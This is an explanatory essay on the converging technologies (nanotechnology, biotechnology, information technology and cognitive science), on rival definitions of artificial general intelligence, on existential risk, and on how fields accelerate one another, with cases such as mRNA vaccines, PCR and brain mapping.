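# Converging technologies (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science) and the case that artificial general intelligence matters most

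## The four technologies, artificial general intelligence and the question

Converging technologies speed up one another's advances or combine to do things that none of them can do alone. The term usually refers to nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, abbreviated as NBIC. The abbreviation entered policy discussion with a 2002 American report. Supporters expected the four fields to merge and transform medicine, work and human abilities. Critics feared that the merger would give small groups access to very destructive tools.

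Some researchers hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, matters more than any of the four technologies. They think AGI would largely determine how fast the others develop and what becomes of them. This view is too vague to assess as it stands, because "matters more" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

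### The four fields

The US National Science Foundation defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at sizes of about 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials show properties they lack in bulk. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. One familiar product is the mRNA vaccine, in which fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres across carry genetic instructions into the body's cells. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler put forward a much narrower idea, molecular manufacturing, in which programmable molecular machines called "assemblers" would build products atom by atom. Some of the most dramatic forecasts about nanotechnology concern assemblers rather than vaccines or coatings.

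Eurostat's *Glossary:Biotechnology* (2021) uses the OECD's definition of biotechnology, which is the application of science and technology to living organisms, or to parts, products and models of them, to change materials and so produce knowledge, goods or services. Since the 1980s, for example, manufacturers have made insulin by inserting the human insulin gene into microbes, growing the microbes in tanks and purifying the hormone they produce.

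Information technology covers the machines, software and networks that store, process and transmit information. Its basic product is the microchip. *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, eds., 2006) describes how manufacturers make microchips by depositing many thin layers of material and etching away what they do not need. Some transistors were only 50 nanometres wide by then, so the microchip was also a product of nanotechnology, which shows how the four fields overlap.

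Cognitive science differs from the other three because it is primarily a field of study and only secondarily a source of products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996), revised in 2023, defines it as the interdisciplinary study of mind and intelligence and lists six disciplines: philosophy, psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics and anthropology. Bainbridge's own chapter in the 2006 book gives an example of a product, an artificial intelligence that would serve as its owner's personal advisor.

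That example also shows that AI had no field of its own in the scheme. Bainbridge and Roco counted the "artificial intelligence aspects of computer science" as one strand of cognitive science, alongside psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience, and saw AI as a link between cognitive science and information technology. The chips and software that AI needs fell under information technology. None of the book's nineteen chapters has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Bainbridge and Roco called cognitive science the least mature of the four fields, and for that reason a very promising one, but they expected nanotechnology to supply the common ground for the others. Putting AGI first therefore changes the structure of the scheme as well as the ranking within it.

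### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

The term AGI is older than the NBIC scheme and first appeared in a discussion of nanotechnology. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* dealt mainly with the arms races that assemblers might set off. Gubrud added that advanced AGI could lead to much the same dangers even if assemblers proved unworkable. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take over from human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

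Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that their co-author Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Many definitions have appeared since, and they differ mainly in the human standard a machine has to meet.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues say an AGI must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and made each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a gap that an average over many school-type exams would have hidden. Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, but they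 compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They give no single score. A system might beat the median person on all ten abilities, reach the 99th percentile on all ten, or fall below the median on one. In the last case, they expect it to struggle with at least some real work.

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by an economic standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires much more than the abilities of one adult, since no single person can do most of the jobs in an economy. The definition also requires autonomy, which Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework grades separately from performance and generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) scores rival definitions against common criteria. It rates the DeepMind framework highly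 for saying exactly what role autonomy plays, but lower on testing, because the framework describes what a future set of tests should look like without supplying one.

These differences matter for any claim about AGI's consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. A machine could pass all their tests, including calculus and story recall, and still be unable to design a vaccine, while another that can prove new theorems could fail because it forgets yesterday's conversation. Arguments that AGI would transform the other technologies depend on a system that can do the work of specialists in those technologies. The broad definition, nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, includes that work, unlike the single-adult definition.

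The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is general and far exceeds the ablest people in every kind of thinking that matters. A system can be general without being superhuman, or superhuman without being general. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

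### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

AI systems now do research-level mathematics, write software, search the web and operate a computer, though they still fail at many long practical tasks. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without written instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of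 fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof had not yet received independent scrutiny when the AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September.

Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and the people who announce it seldom give one. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." As the AGI Society points out, neither man named a test or a threshold, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Even on a single benchmark, a model's score can depend on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its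 tools, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward result that a model's apparent intelligence then varies with its software.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that it came with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Goertzel, after using Astra, found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is one expert's experience with one released model. A stronger model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which, if it holds up, will be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI in general lacks such a spark. A system that did only what experts already do, but a hundred times faster, could also change a field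 a great deal without meeting Goertzel's standard.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Permanence distinguishes it from other disasters, however large. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people and a tenth of the world's, but the population recovered and passed its old level. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity today would kill about 800 million people, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed far fewer people.

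Existential catastrophe can't be defined simply as human extinction, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. Extinction is a catastrophe because it comes too early. The part of the definition that concerns lost prospects is also difficult, because prospects can be partly lost. A tyranny that fell after ten thousand years would have deprived humanity of a great deal, but not everything. One answer is to count an event as existential when it destroys a large share of the value that humanity could have expected. This makes the line a matter of degree, which is less tidy but probably closer to what people worry about.

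The distinction can change how technologies rank. One technology might be the most likely to kill a hundred million people and another the most likely to end human history, so anyone who calls one "the most dangerous" needs to say which kind of danger they mean.

### Three meanings of "most consequential"

The statement that AGI is the most consequential technology can make any of these claims:

- The effect claim: AGI will change the world more than any other technology, for better or worse.
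- The risk claim: AGI carries a larger risk of catastrophe, and in particular of existential catastrophe, than any other technology.
- The effort claim: an extra person or an extra million dollars does more good when it goes into making AGI turn out well than when it goes into work on any other technology.

Bostrom supports the effect claim when he calls superintelligence the last invention people would need to make, because it would be better at inventing than they are. In the same essay he leaves open whether the results would be good or bad. Someone who thinks AGI will be easy to control can therefore accept the effect claim and reject the risk claim.

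Convergence makes both claims harder to judge because it is less clear which technology deserves credit for a result. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expected human-level AI to speed up the development of nanosystems, and assemblers in turn to build far more powerful computers. If both things happened, the combined result could be credited to either technology. The fairest test is to ask how much the other fields would still achieve without AGI, and then to do the same for each of the others. Risks are similarly hard to attribute. If someone used an AI system to design a virus, the deaths would count as both AI and biological harms, and anyone comparing the two totals would have to decide where to include them.

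The effort claim is about what one more unit of work would change, and it can be false even when the effect claim is true. If, to use invented numbers, the stakes in AGI are worth 1,000 units and the stakes in preventing pandemics 100, AGI may still be the worse use of another million dollars. AGI might already attract so much money, or be so hard to influence, that the extra million raises the chance of a good outcome by only one in ten million, while the same sum spent on pandemic prevention raises it by one in a hundred thousand. The expected gain is the stakes multiplied by the change in probability, which is 0.0001 units for AGI and 0.001 for pandemics. The money therefore does ten times as much good in pandemic prevention, even though the stakes in AGI are ten times larger. Other numbers could reverse this result, so the size of the stakes alone doesn't determine where more effort would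 do the most good.

Most disputes about AGI and the converging technologies bear on only one or two of these claims. Whether AGI would bring the other technologies with it and whether a shortage of intelligence holds them back are questions about effect. They bear on risk only if faster progress is also more dangerous. Evidence about AI and biological weapons bears on risk, as does the argument that AGI differs from other tools because it can act on its own. The order in which technologies arrive also affects risk, since a defence is more useful if it comes before the threat, and it matters for effort as far as anyone can change that order. Settling the effort claim requires an estimate of the stakes in each field and some idea of how much work is already under way there and how much difference more work would make.

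## What "convergence" means

In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop in Washington on how the four NBIC fields might combine. The roughly 50 presentations were by scientists, managers from companies such as IBM, and politicians including Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, officials at the Foundation, edited the contributions into a report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which appeared in June 2002. Most later accounts of converging technologies either follow this report or dispute it.

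### The American definition

Roco and Bainbridge defined convergence as the "synergistic combination" of the four fields, each of which was already advancing quickly. They drew the fields as the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The six edges represent pairs of fields, the four faces represent groups of three, and the whole solid represents all four together. Bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data, belongs on the edge between biotechnology and information technology. The drawing shows the possible combinations but not how strong they are. Its edges are all the same length, although in 2002 biologists already depended on computers and few cognitive scientists had any use for nanotechnology.

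Four principles support the definition. The first is material unity at the nanoscale. Everything consists of atoms and molecules, and many of the structures that matter to the four fields, such as genes, transistors and the gaps between nerve cells, have parts nanometres or tens of nanometres across. Roco and Bainbridge inferred that control of matter at this size would give all four fields a common basis. The second is that work at the borders between fields produces transforming tools, instruments and methods that open up new research on both sides. *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2012) offers some historical support, citing a comparison by Zucker and Darby, who concluded that new instruments were crucial to the growth of both biotechnology and nanotechnology.

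The third principle concerns hierarchical systems, in which atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, cells form people and people form societies. Roco and Bainbridge expected better mathematics and computing to let researchers follow the effects of a change from one level to the next. The fourth principle is that combining the technologies can now improve human performance, including health, learning, the senses and strength. Unlike the other three, it is an aim as well as a claim about the world.

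The argument rests mostly on material unity, but two fields can study things made of the same atoms without sharing any problems. Chemistry doesn't help correct the grammar of a printed sentence, even though the sentence is made of molecules. *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities* (Andler, Barthelmé et al., 2008), a study for the European Commission, found that very little of cognitive science dealt with anything at the nanoscale. Molecules carry signals between nerve cells, but few cognitive scientists would find that relevant to their work.

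### The European definition

The European Commission responded by setting up a group of 25 experts, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) presented the group's conclusions. The group noticed that the full American title named a purpose, "improving human performance", followed by a list of technologies, and that others had begun to use the same pattern with different purposes. For example, a Norwegian researcher had proposed converging technologies for waters that produce more salmon, with a list that included genomics, environmental science and economics.

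The group defined converging technologies as enabling technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". An enabling technology helps development in many areas and is not tied to one application. Nanotechnology is an enabling technology, but it does not amount to convergence by itself, however many industries it changes. The other fields have to help it in return. For instance, nanotechnologists give biologists finer probes and sensors, and biologists show nanotechnologists how cells recognise molecules and move them to the right place.

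The second condition is a common goal, and any field the goal requires can belong to the convergence, including economics, law and philosophy. The group's examples of goals include treating obesity and getting computers to process ordinary language. The group also wanted a different kind of goal from the American one, and summed up its preference as engineering "for" the mind and body rather than "of" them. This would include a device that helps people monitor their own health but exclude an implant to raise a healthy person's intelligence.

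Nordmann later explained the contrast in *Knots and Strands* (2007). On the American view, he argues, convergence is already "out there", and people can prepare for it or perhaps steer it a little. On the European view, technologies converge only when people choose a goal and bring them together to reach it. The American report therefore treats convergence as a fact about nature and the course of technology, while the European report treats it as a political choice. The American claim would be false if the four fields kept advancing separately. That would not refute the European definition, but a government could choose a bad goal, or none.

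The difference also affects what it means to call one technology the most consequential. If convergence is a single process already under way, researchers can expect one answer to which technology drives it, but if each goal has its own convergence, the answer may vary by goal. AI is central to processing language, but it might matter much less than new membranes to a clean water programme. Anyone who uses the European definition and thinks AGI matters most has to show that it would help with nearly every goal worth pursuing.

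Nordmann was a party to this dispute, and the two sides were closer than he suggests. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* (2003) pointed out that Roco and Bainbridge's report called for a national research programme and changes to schooling. There would be little need for either if convergence were going to happen unaided. Nordmann's own group called it certain that converging technologies would shape daily life in Europe. American usage has since moved towards the European definition. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring Convergence in Science and Engineering* (2021), the economist Julia Lane reminded participants that the National Science Foundation now describes convergence as using many approaches to solve complex problems tied to a need of society.

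### Ideas that resemble convergence

Petersen, Arroyave and Pavlidis, in *Methods for measuring social and conceptual dimensions of convergence science* (2023), distinguish convergence from other interdisciplinary work in two ways. Convergence brings together fields that started far apart, and it addresses a problem set in advance, usually by a funding body. The Human Genome Project is one of their examples. A chemist and a physicist who work together because they share an interest in crystals are doing interdisciplinary work but not convergence, since their fields are already close and nobody has set the problem for them.

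An older meaning of "convergence" comes from the media and electronics industries, where it refers to combining the telephone, screen, camera and internet connection, which used to need separate machines, into one device. This can happen without any new relation between the sciences behind them.

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines with superhuman intelligence drive technical progress so fast that a graph of it becomes almost vertical. Berloznik, Casert and colleagues (2006), in *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies*, a study for the European Parliament, found that this idea was closely mixed with convergence in public debate, where the NBIC fields would supposedly bring about the singularity. Convergence is a separate claim about how fields affect one another, and it can be slow. Progress could also accelerate sharply within a single field,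 for example if AI systems improved their own software.

### Rival lists of technologies

Two years before the American report, the computer scientist Bill Joy had grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because of the danger they posed, warning that they were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation critical of new technologies, relabelled the NBIC fields BANG, after the units they manipulate (bits, atoms, neurons and genes).

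The most recent well-known list has a commercial purpose. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, starts from eight domains. It matches 238 smaller technologies from these domains with one another and keeps 23 combinations that already had applications and had seen recent breakthroughs. One uses predictive models to test new materials on a computer before anyone makes them. The lists differ considerably in where they place AI.

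| List | Members | Where AI belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Joy (2000) | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics | With robotics |
| NBIC (2002) | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, cognitive science | Partly in cognitive science, partly in information technology |
| BANG (2003) | Bits, atoms, neurons, genes | Mainly with bits |
| World Economic Forum (2025) | AI, omni computing, engineering biology, spatial intelligence, robotics, advanced materials, next-generation energy, quantum technologies | A domain of its own |

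The World Economic Forum also calls AI a "key enabler" that makes many of the combinations commercially viable. This is weak evidence for putting AGI first, because the Forum was judging existing AI by its value to business, partly from a survey of 2,000 executives. The Forum also uses "convergence" narrowly, for the second of three phases. Companies first combine technologies, then reorganise their supply and production around the combination, and finally benefit as networks of users and partners grow. A laboratory discovery that joined two sciences would therefore not count as convergence until it had changed an industry.

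### Three products under the two definitions

The American definition of convergence is so broad that it does little to distinguish a new stage in the history of technology. The smartphone, the standard example of convergence in the media sense, also meets the American definition, because its chips combine nanotechnology with information technology and its designers drew on psychology to make the touchscreen easy to use. Almost anything else with a modern chip in it, including a washing machine, also combines nanotechnology with information technology.

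It is less certain that the smartphone meets the European definition. Its technologies do enable one another, since better chips run the software that engineers use to design the next generation of chips. A common goal is harder to identify, because manufacturers wanted to sell a device that people could use for almost anything, and no public body chose that goal. The definition does not specify who has to set the goal or how specific it must be, so the smartphone qualifies if a company's product plan is enough, but not if convergence requires a public agenda.

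The mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 is a stronger case. Its fatty nanoparticle protects the fragile genetic message from the body's enzymes on the way into cells, which then make a harmless viral protein that the immune system learns to recognize. Researchers designed the message on computers within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The vaccine therefore combines nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, though it draws little on cognitive science. Petersen and colleagues count its rapid development among the successes of convergence.

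The vaccine also had a clear goal that governments funded, so it meets the European definition, though its history fits less well. By 2018 doctors were already using similar nanoparticles to deliver a drug for a rare nerve disease, and biologists had worked on mRNA for decades with various uses in mind. Much of the help the fields gave one another came before anyone chose this goal. The choice explains why the parts came together so quickly in 2020, but not why they were available.

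A speech implant comes closest to using all four fields. It records activity in the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and larynx while a paralysed person tries to talk. Software trained on the person's earlier attempts matches the signals to speech sounds, and a language model picks the most likely words. Cognitive science and information technology are essential. Biotechnology, broadly defined, provides materials that brain tissue will tolerate. Nanotechnology contributes mainly through the chips, because the electrodes are usually far larger than 100 nanometres.

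The implant easily meets the European definition. Neuroscientists told engineers where to place the electrodes, neuroscientists learned more about speech from the recordings, and everyone was trying to give people back their voices. In 2004, Nordmann gave a similar example, an artificial hand under development at Lund University that the wearer would control through signals from muscles or nerves. It is less clear whether the implant meets the fourth principle of the American definition. It greatly improves what the patient can do, but it is still slower than ordinary speech, and Roco and Bainbridge had also hoped to improve the abilities of healthy people.

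All three products also fit the plainer definition, under which technologies converge if they speed one another up or gain new abilities together. This definition does not depend on the unity of matter, and it covers accidental as well as deliberate convergence. It is less ambitious than either report's, but it leaves open how much each field contributed. Information technology is the only field that was indispensable in all three cases.

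### The charge that "convergence" is a funding label

Some critics think the term has more to do with funding than with research. Andler and colleagues concluded that the NBIC idea grew out of the US nanotechnology programme and served largely to secure more money for it. This is plausible, since Roco was the National Science Foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology. People whom Andler and colleagues interviewed in the United States said that Americans had not taken the grandest visions at face value. The country never had a national policy on convergence, although Europeans thought they were responding to one. Many scientists in the four fields did not use the term, and some had never heard of it. According to Nanowerk's *The debate about converging technologies*, the term was much less common in scientific papers than in the work of ethics committees and social scientists.

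The OECD's *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014) likewise calls NBIC a "visioning exercise" rather than an observation of a trend. Its account of the motive cites Andler and colleagues, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence. The OECD also warns that too much emphasis on the label may hinder actual convergence in laboratories and companies. It distinguishes "converging technologies", an umbrella term for future promise, from "technology convergence", a term for particular cases that have already happened.

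Bainbridge and Roco reply that the unification is real, and in their chapter *Progressive Convergence* they describe it as "rapidly taking place today". In *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation*, Helbing and Ienca (2024) say that converging technologies have begun to realise their potential in nearly every area of life, from power grids that use AI to implants that deliver drugs. They accept that the concept long lacked a clear definition and propose one based on the spread of sensors and computing through objects and bodies and the fading boundary between physical, digital and biological things. Many of their examples are still in development, and several, such as drones that monitor crops, involve only one or two of the original four fields.

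A claim can be true even if the motive for making it is doubtful. The best evidence on both sides comes from Andler and colleagues themselves, and it suggests that the label exaggerated a real process. They collected more than 100 fields in which someone had reported or predicted convergence, sorted them into eight areas, and asked experts how far current research was from the visions. The gap was considerable in every area and widest in synthetic biology and in the enhancement of the brain and body. They found little sign of major advances involving all four fields, but they did find real convergence between two or three of them, including in parts of neuroscience that could not have advanced otherwise.

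### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, makes a different criticism, about how people reason about converging technologies. He describes a type of argument that begins with a technology that might be possible, then treats it as if it were certain, and concludes that its consequences need attention now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some advocates go on to say that anyone who doubts this research today is complicit in deaths, which assumes that the research will succeed.

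Nordmann argues that reasoning that depends on such a shift does not deserve to be taken seriously as foresight. He adds that ethical attention is scarce, and time spent on unlikely futures is lost to technologies that are already changing people's lives. He also argues that some of the questions make no sense, because they ask people to judge a world in which human beings themselves would be different. He does not object to conditional statements in themselves. He accepts the warning that the Netherlands will flood if global warming continues, because it leads people to examine whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it.

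Defenders of speculative ethics reply that an unlikely outcome can still justify preparation if it is bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives is an expected loss of a thousand lives, which most governments would spend money to prevent. Berloznik and colleagues also credit the most extreme optimists and pessimists with giving early warning and bringing sensitive issues into the open, though they feared that both camps would crowd out discussion of ordinary research. The expected-loss argument is sound, but it requires an estimate of the probability, which means examining the "if", as Nordmann asked.

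His criticism is more useful for judging arguments than for predicting which technologies will fail. His examples in 2007 included machines that read information from the brain, increasingly autonomous machines, and molecular manufacturing. Implants now decode attempted speech and AI agents carry out long tasks unaided, while molecular manufacturing is still a proposal. Applied to AGI, his criticism means that an argument that begins with what AGI could do for the other technologies needs separate reasons to expect a system with those abilities.

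### Measuring convergence

Researchers have tried to measure convergence by counting publications and patents. Petersen and colleagues studied 655,386 publications by 9,121 brain scientists. They used the papers' medical subject headings to measure how far apart the topics were, and the authors' departments to measure how far apart their training was. The distinction matters because a team of biologists can write about computing without including a computer scientist. Papers that fully combined distant topics received 11.4% more citations, and those whose authors' disciplines best matched the topics gained a further 2.7%. However, citations measure other researchers' attention, and a widely cited paper may not lead to a working product.

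Researchers usually identify convergence in patents by looking for inventions that belong to more than one technical class. *An approach to identify emergent topics of technological convergence*, a study of 3D printing, counts a patent as convergent if examiners gave it two or more codes from the international classification. The method is simple and covers millions of inventions, but it depends on where the classifiers drew their boundaries. Leydesdorff (2009), in *Patent Classifications as Indicators of Intellectual Organization*, tested it on 138,751 international applications from 2006 and found that the classes were too weakly connected to give a good map of how technologies relate.

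Even a clear trend in such data may have little to do with NBIC. The website PatentWorld reports that, among patents spanning several sections of a similar classification, the share that paired physics with electricity rose from 12.5% to 37.5% between 1976 and 2025. The physics section includes computing and the electricity section includes telecommunications, so much of this rise may reflect the older convergence of computers, phones and media. Researchers can look for links between nanotechnology and biotechnology at a finer level of the classification, where both have their own classes. Cognitive science has no class of its own, so patent classes alone cannot show whether all four fields are converging.

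## How one technology speeds up another

Patents and papers can show that two fields overlap, but not which one helped the other. Spohrer and Engelbart (2003), in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, compared convergence to co-evolution, in which two species, such as a butterfly and a flowering plant, each change in response to the other. The comparison suggests that fields help each other about equally, which may not be true. One field can help another by supplying ideas to combine, an instrument, a cheaper input or a method of invention, and each works differently.

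### Combinations of ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) presents an economic model in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Each of n ideas can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty ideas give 190 pairs and forty give 780, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs.

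*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. The 4,950 pairs produce about 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these produce 61 more ideas. Growth looks steady for several rounds and then speeds up sharply, as the total rises from 210 to 319, then 607, 1,939 and almost 19,000.

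Researchers still have to examine all these pairs, however. At 100 pairs a year, 190 pairs take about two years and 780 take nearly eight. Once there are more pairs than researchers can examine, new ideas only make the queue longer. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn a surplus of possible ideas into usable ones, not the supply of ideas. A technology that helps sort and test combinations should therefore do more for growth than one that only suggests new combinations.

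Scientists had complained about this limit long before Weitzman. Spohrer and Engelbart quote the engineer Vannevar Bush, who wrote in 1945 that researchers could not find time to grasp the results of thousands of others. Bush's example was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity had no influence for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to build on it.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA, shows that a useful combination of existing knowledge can go unnoticed. Kary Mullis devised it in 1983 from things biologists already knew. Heat separates the two strands of a DNA molecule, short pieces of DNA mark where copying should start, and an enzyme builds the missing half of each strand. Each cycle doubles the DNA, so thirty cycles turn one molecule into about a billion. Heat destroyed the first enzyme Mullis's colleagues used, so they had to add more in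 each cycle. They solved this by using a heat-resistant enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium. Other biologists had described that enzyme in 1976 with no such use in mind.

Weitzman's pairs are a simplification, since PCR needed more than two ideas and most random pairs are nonsense. Ideas also differ in value. If later ideas bring smaller improvements, an economy needs ever more of them to keep growing at the same rate.

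### Shared instruments and cheaper inputs

Two fields can help each other without combining any ideas if they use the same instrument. Engineers in Berlin built the first electron microscope in 1931. It forms images with electrons, which reveal much finer detail than visible light. Chipmakers now use electron microscopes to inspect transistors, biologists use them to work out the shapes of frozen proteins, and neuroscientists use them to trace nerve cells through thin slices of brain. Around 2013 biologists began to use detectors that register electrons directly and are made in much the same way as camera chips. Chipmaking methods sped up biology by improving the images so much that biologists could soon see many proteins in nearly atomic detail.

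A cheaper input makes new kinds of project affordable. Reading one human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later. At the old price nobody would have read the DNA of every microbe in a bucket of seawater, but biologists now do this routinely. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that databases of such sequences double in size every four years. They describe the expert who looks through the data for anything odd as a bottleneck, the slowest necessary step. Cheap sequencing has therefore brought biologists to the limit that Weitzman described, where there are far more possible discoveries than people to examine them.

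### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

Some technologies help almost every field. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its usual meaning in 1995. Such a technology spreads across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further invention where people use it. The electric motor is an example. Many factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

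Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also described a return effect. Better motors give machine makers a reason to design new machines, and the demand for those machines gives motor makers a reason to improve their motors. The makers of the general-purpose technology, in this case the motor, mostly get money from the machine makers and don't need to learn anything from them.

A method of invention is a technology whose main product is other inventions. The economist Zvi Griliches used the idea in 1957 to describe hybrid corn. Breeders pollinated each corn plant with its own pollen for several generations to get pure lines, then crossed the lines to produce higher-yielding seed. A hybrid that did well in Iowa could do badly in Alabama, so breeders repeated the procedure for each region. This method of producing new varieties was worth far more than any single variety.

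In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) argue that AI could be a general-purpose method of invention. Hybrid breeding is also a method of invention, but its range is narrow, while the motor has a wide range but mainly produces motion. They think this use of AI may have a larger effect than automation, such as a robot taking over a welding job. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, likewise considers the breadth of AI more interesting than its effect on any one branch of research.

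Computers and microscopes were general methods of invention in this sense before AI, but AI can take over more of the work. A person must interpret the image a microscope produces, whereas an AI system can also do some of the interpreting, which is part of what Weitzman thought was scarce. In 2018 this was mostly a prediction, and the best evidence since then comes from biology.

### Which field helps which

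In the table below, AI counts as part of information technology, and the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. An influence is strong if current work in the receiving field would be much slower without it, moderate if it matters to one part of the field, and weak if it is still experimental or has only a minor use.

| From | To nanotechnology | To biotechnology | To information technology | To cognitive science |
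|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nanotechnology** | – | Strong: nanoparticles that carry mRNA into cells | Strong: the transistors on every chip | Moderate: fine silicon probes that record hundreds of nerve cells at once |
| **Biotechnology** | Weak: folded DNA as scaffolding for tiny structures | – | Weak: data storage in DNA | Strong: light-sensitive proteins that let researchers switch nerve cells on and off |
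| **Information technology** | Strong for chip design, moderate for new materials | Strong: protein structure prediction and design | – | Strong: software that traces nerve cells through brain images |
| **Cognitive science** | None of importance | Weak: maps of brain function that guide the placing of implants | Strong in the past, weak now: artificial neural networks | – |

Computing depends on nanoscale fabrication more than any other field in the table depends on another. To print the finest parts of a modern chip, a machine fires a laser at droplets of tin, which give off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Extremely smooth mirrors project a pattern of this light onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating, and the pattern determines where the factory etches each layer. Smaller transistors let a chip do more calculations for the same energy, and without decades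 of such gains nobody could afford to train today's AI models.

Computing also helps fabrication. Light blurs at this scale, so a pattern with sharp corners would print with rounded ones. Engineers use software to distort the pattern first so that it prints in the right shape. This takes an enormous amount of calculation, which today's chips do to help make the next generation of chips. This is the clearest case in the table of two fields that keep speeding each other up.

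Brain mapping is one example of how computing speeds up cognitive science. Researchers cut a brain into thousands of thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then follows the outline of every cell from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 the FlyWire group published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells and some 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain that contained around 500 million connections, far too many for any team to trace by hand. A wiring map doesn't explain how the brain produces thought, and it is of little use to a linguist, so computing has sped up some parts of cognitive science much more than others.

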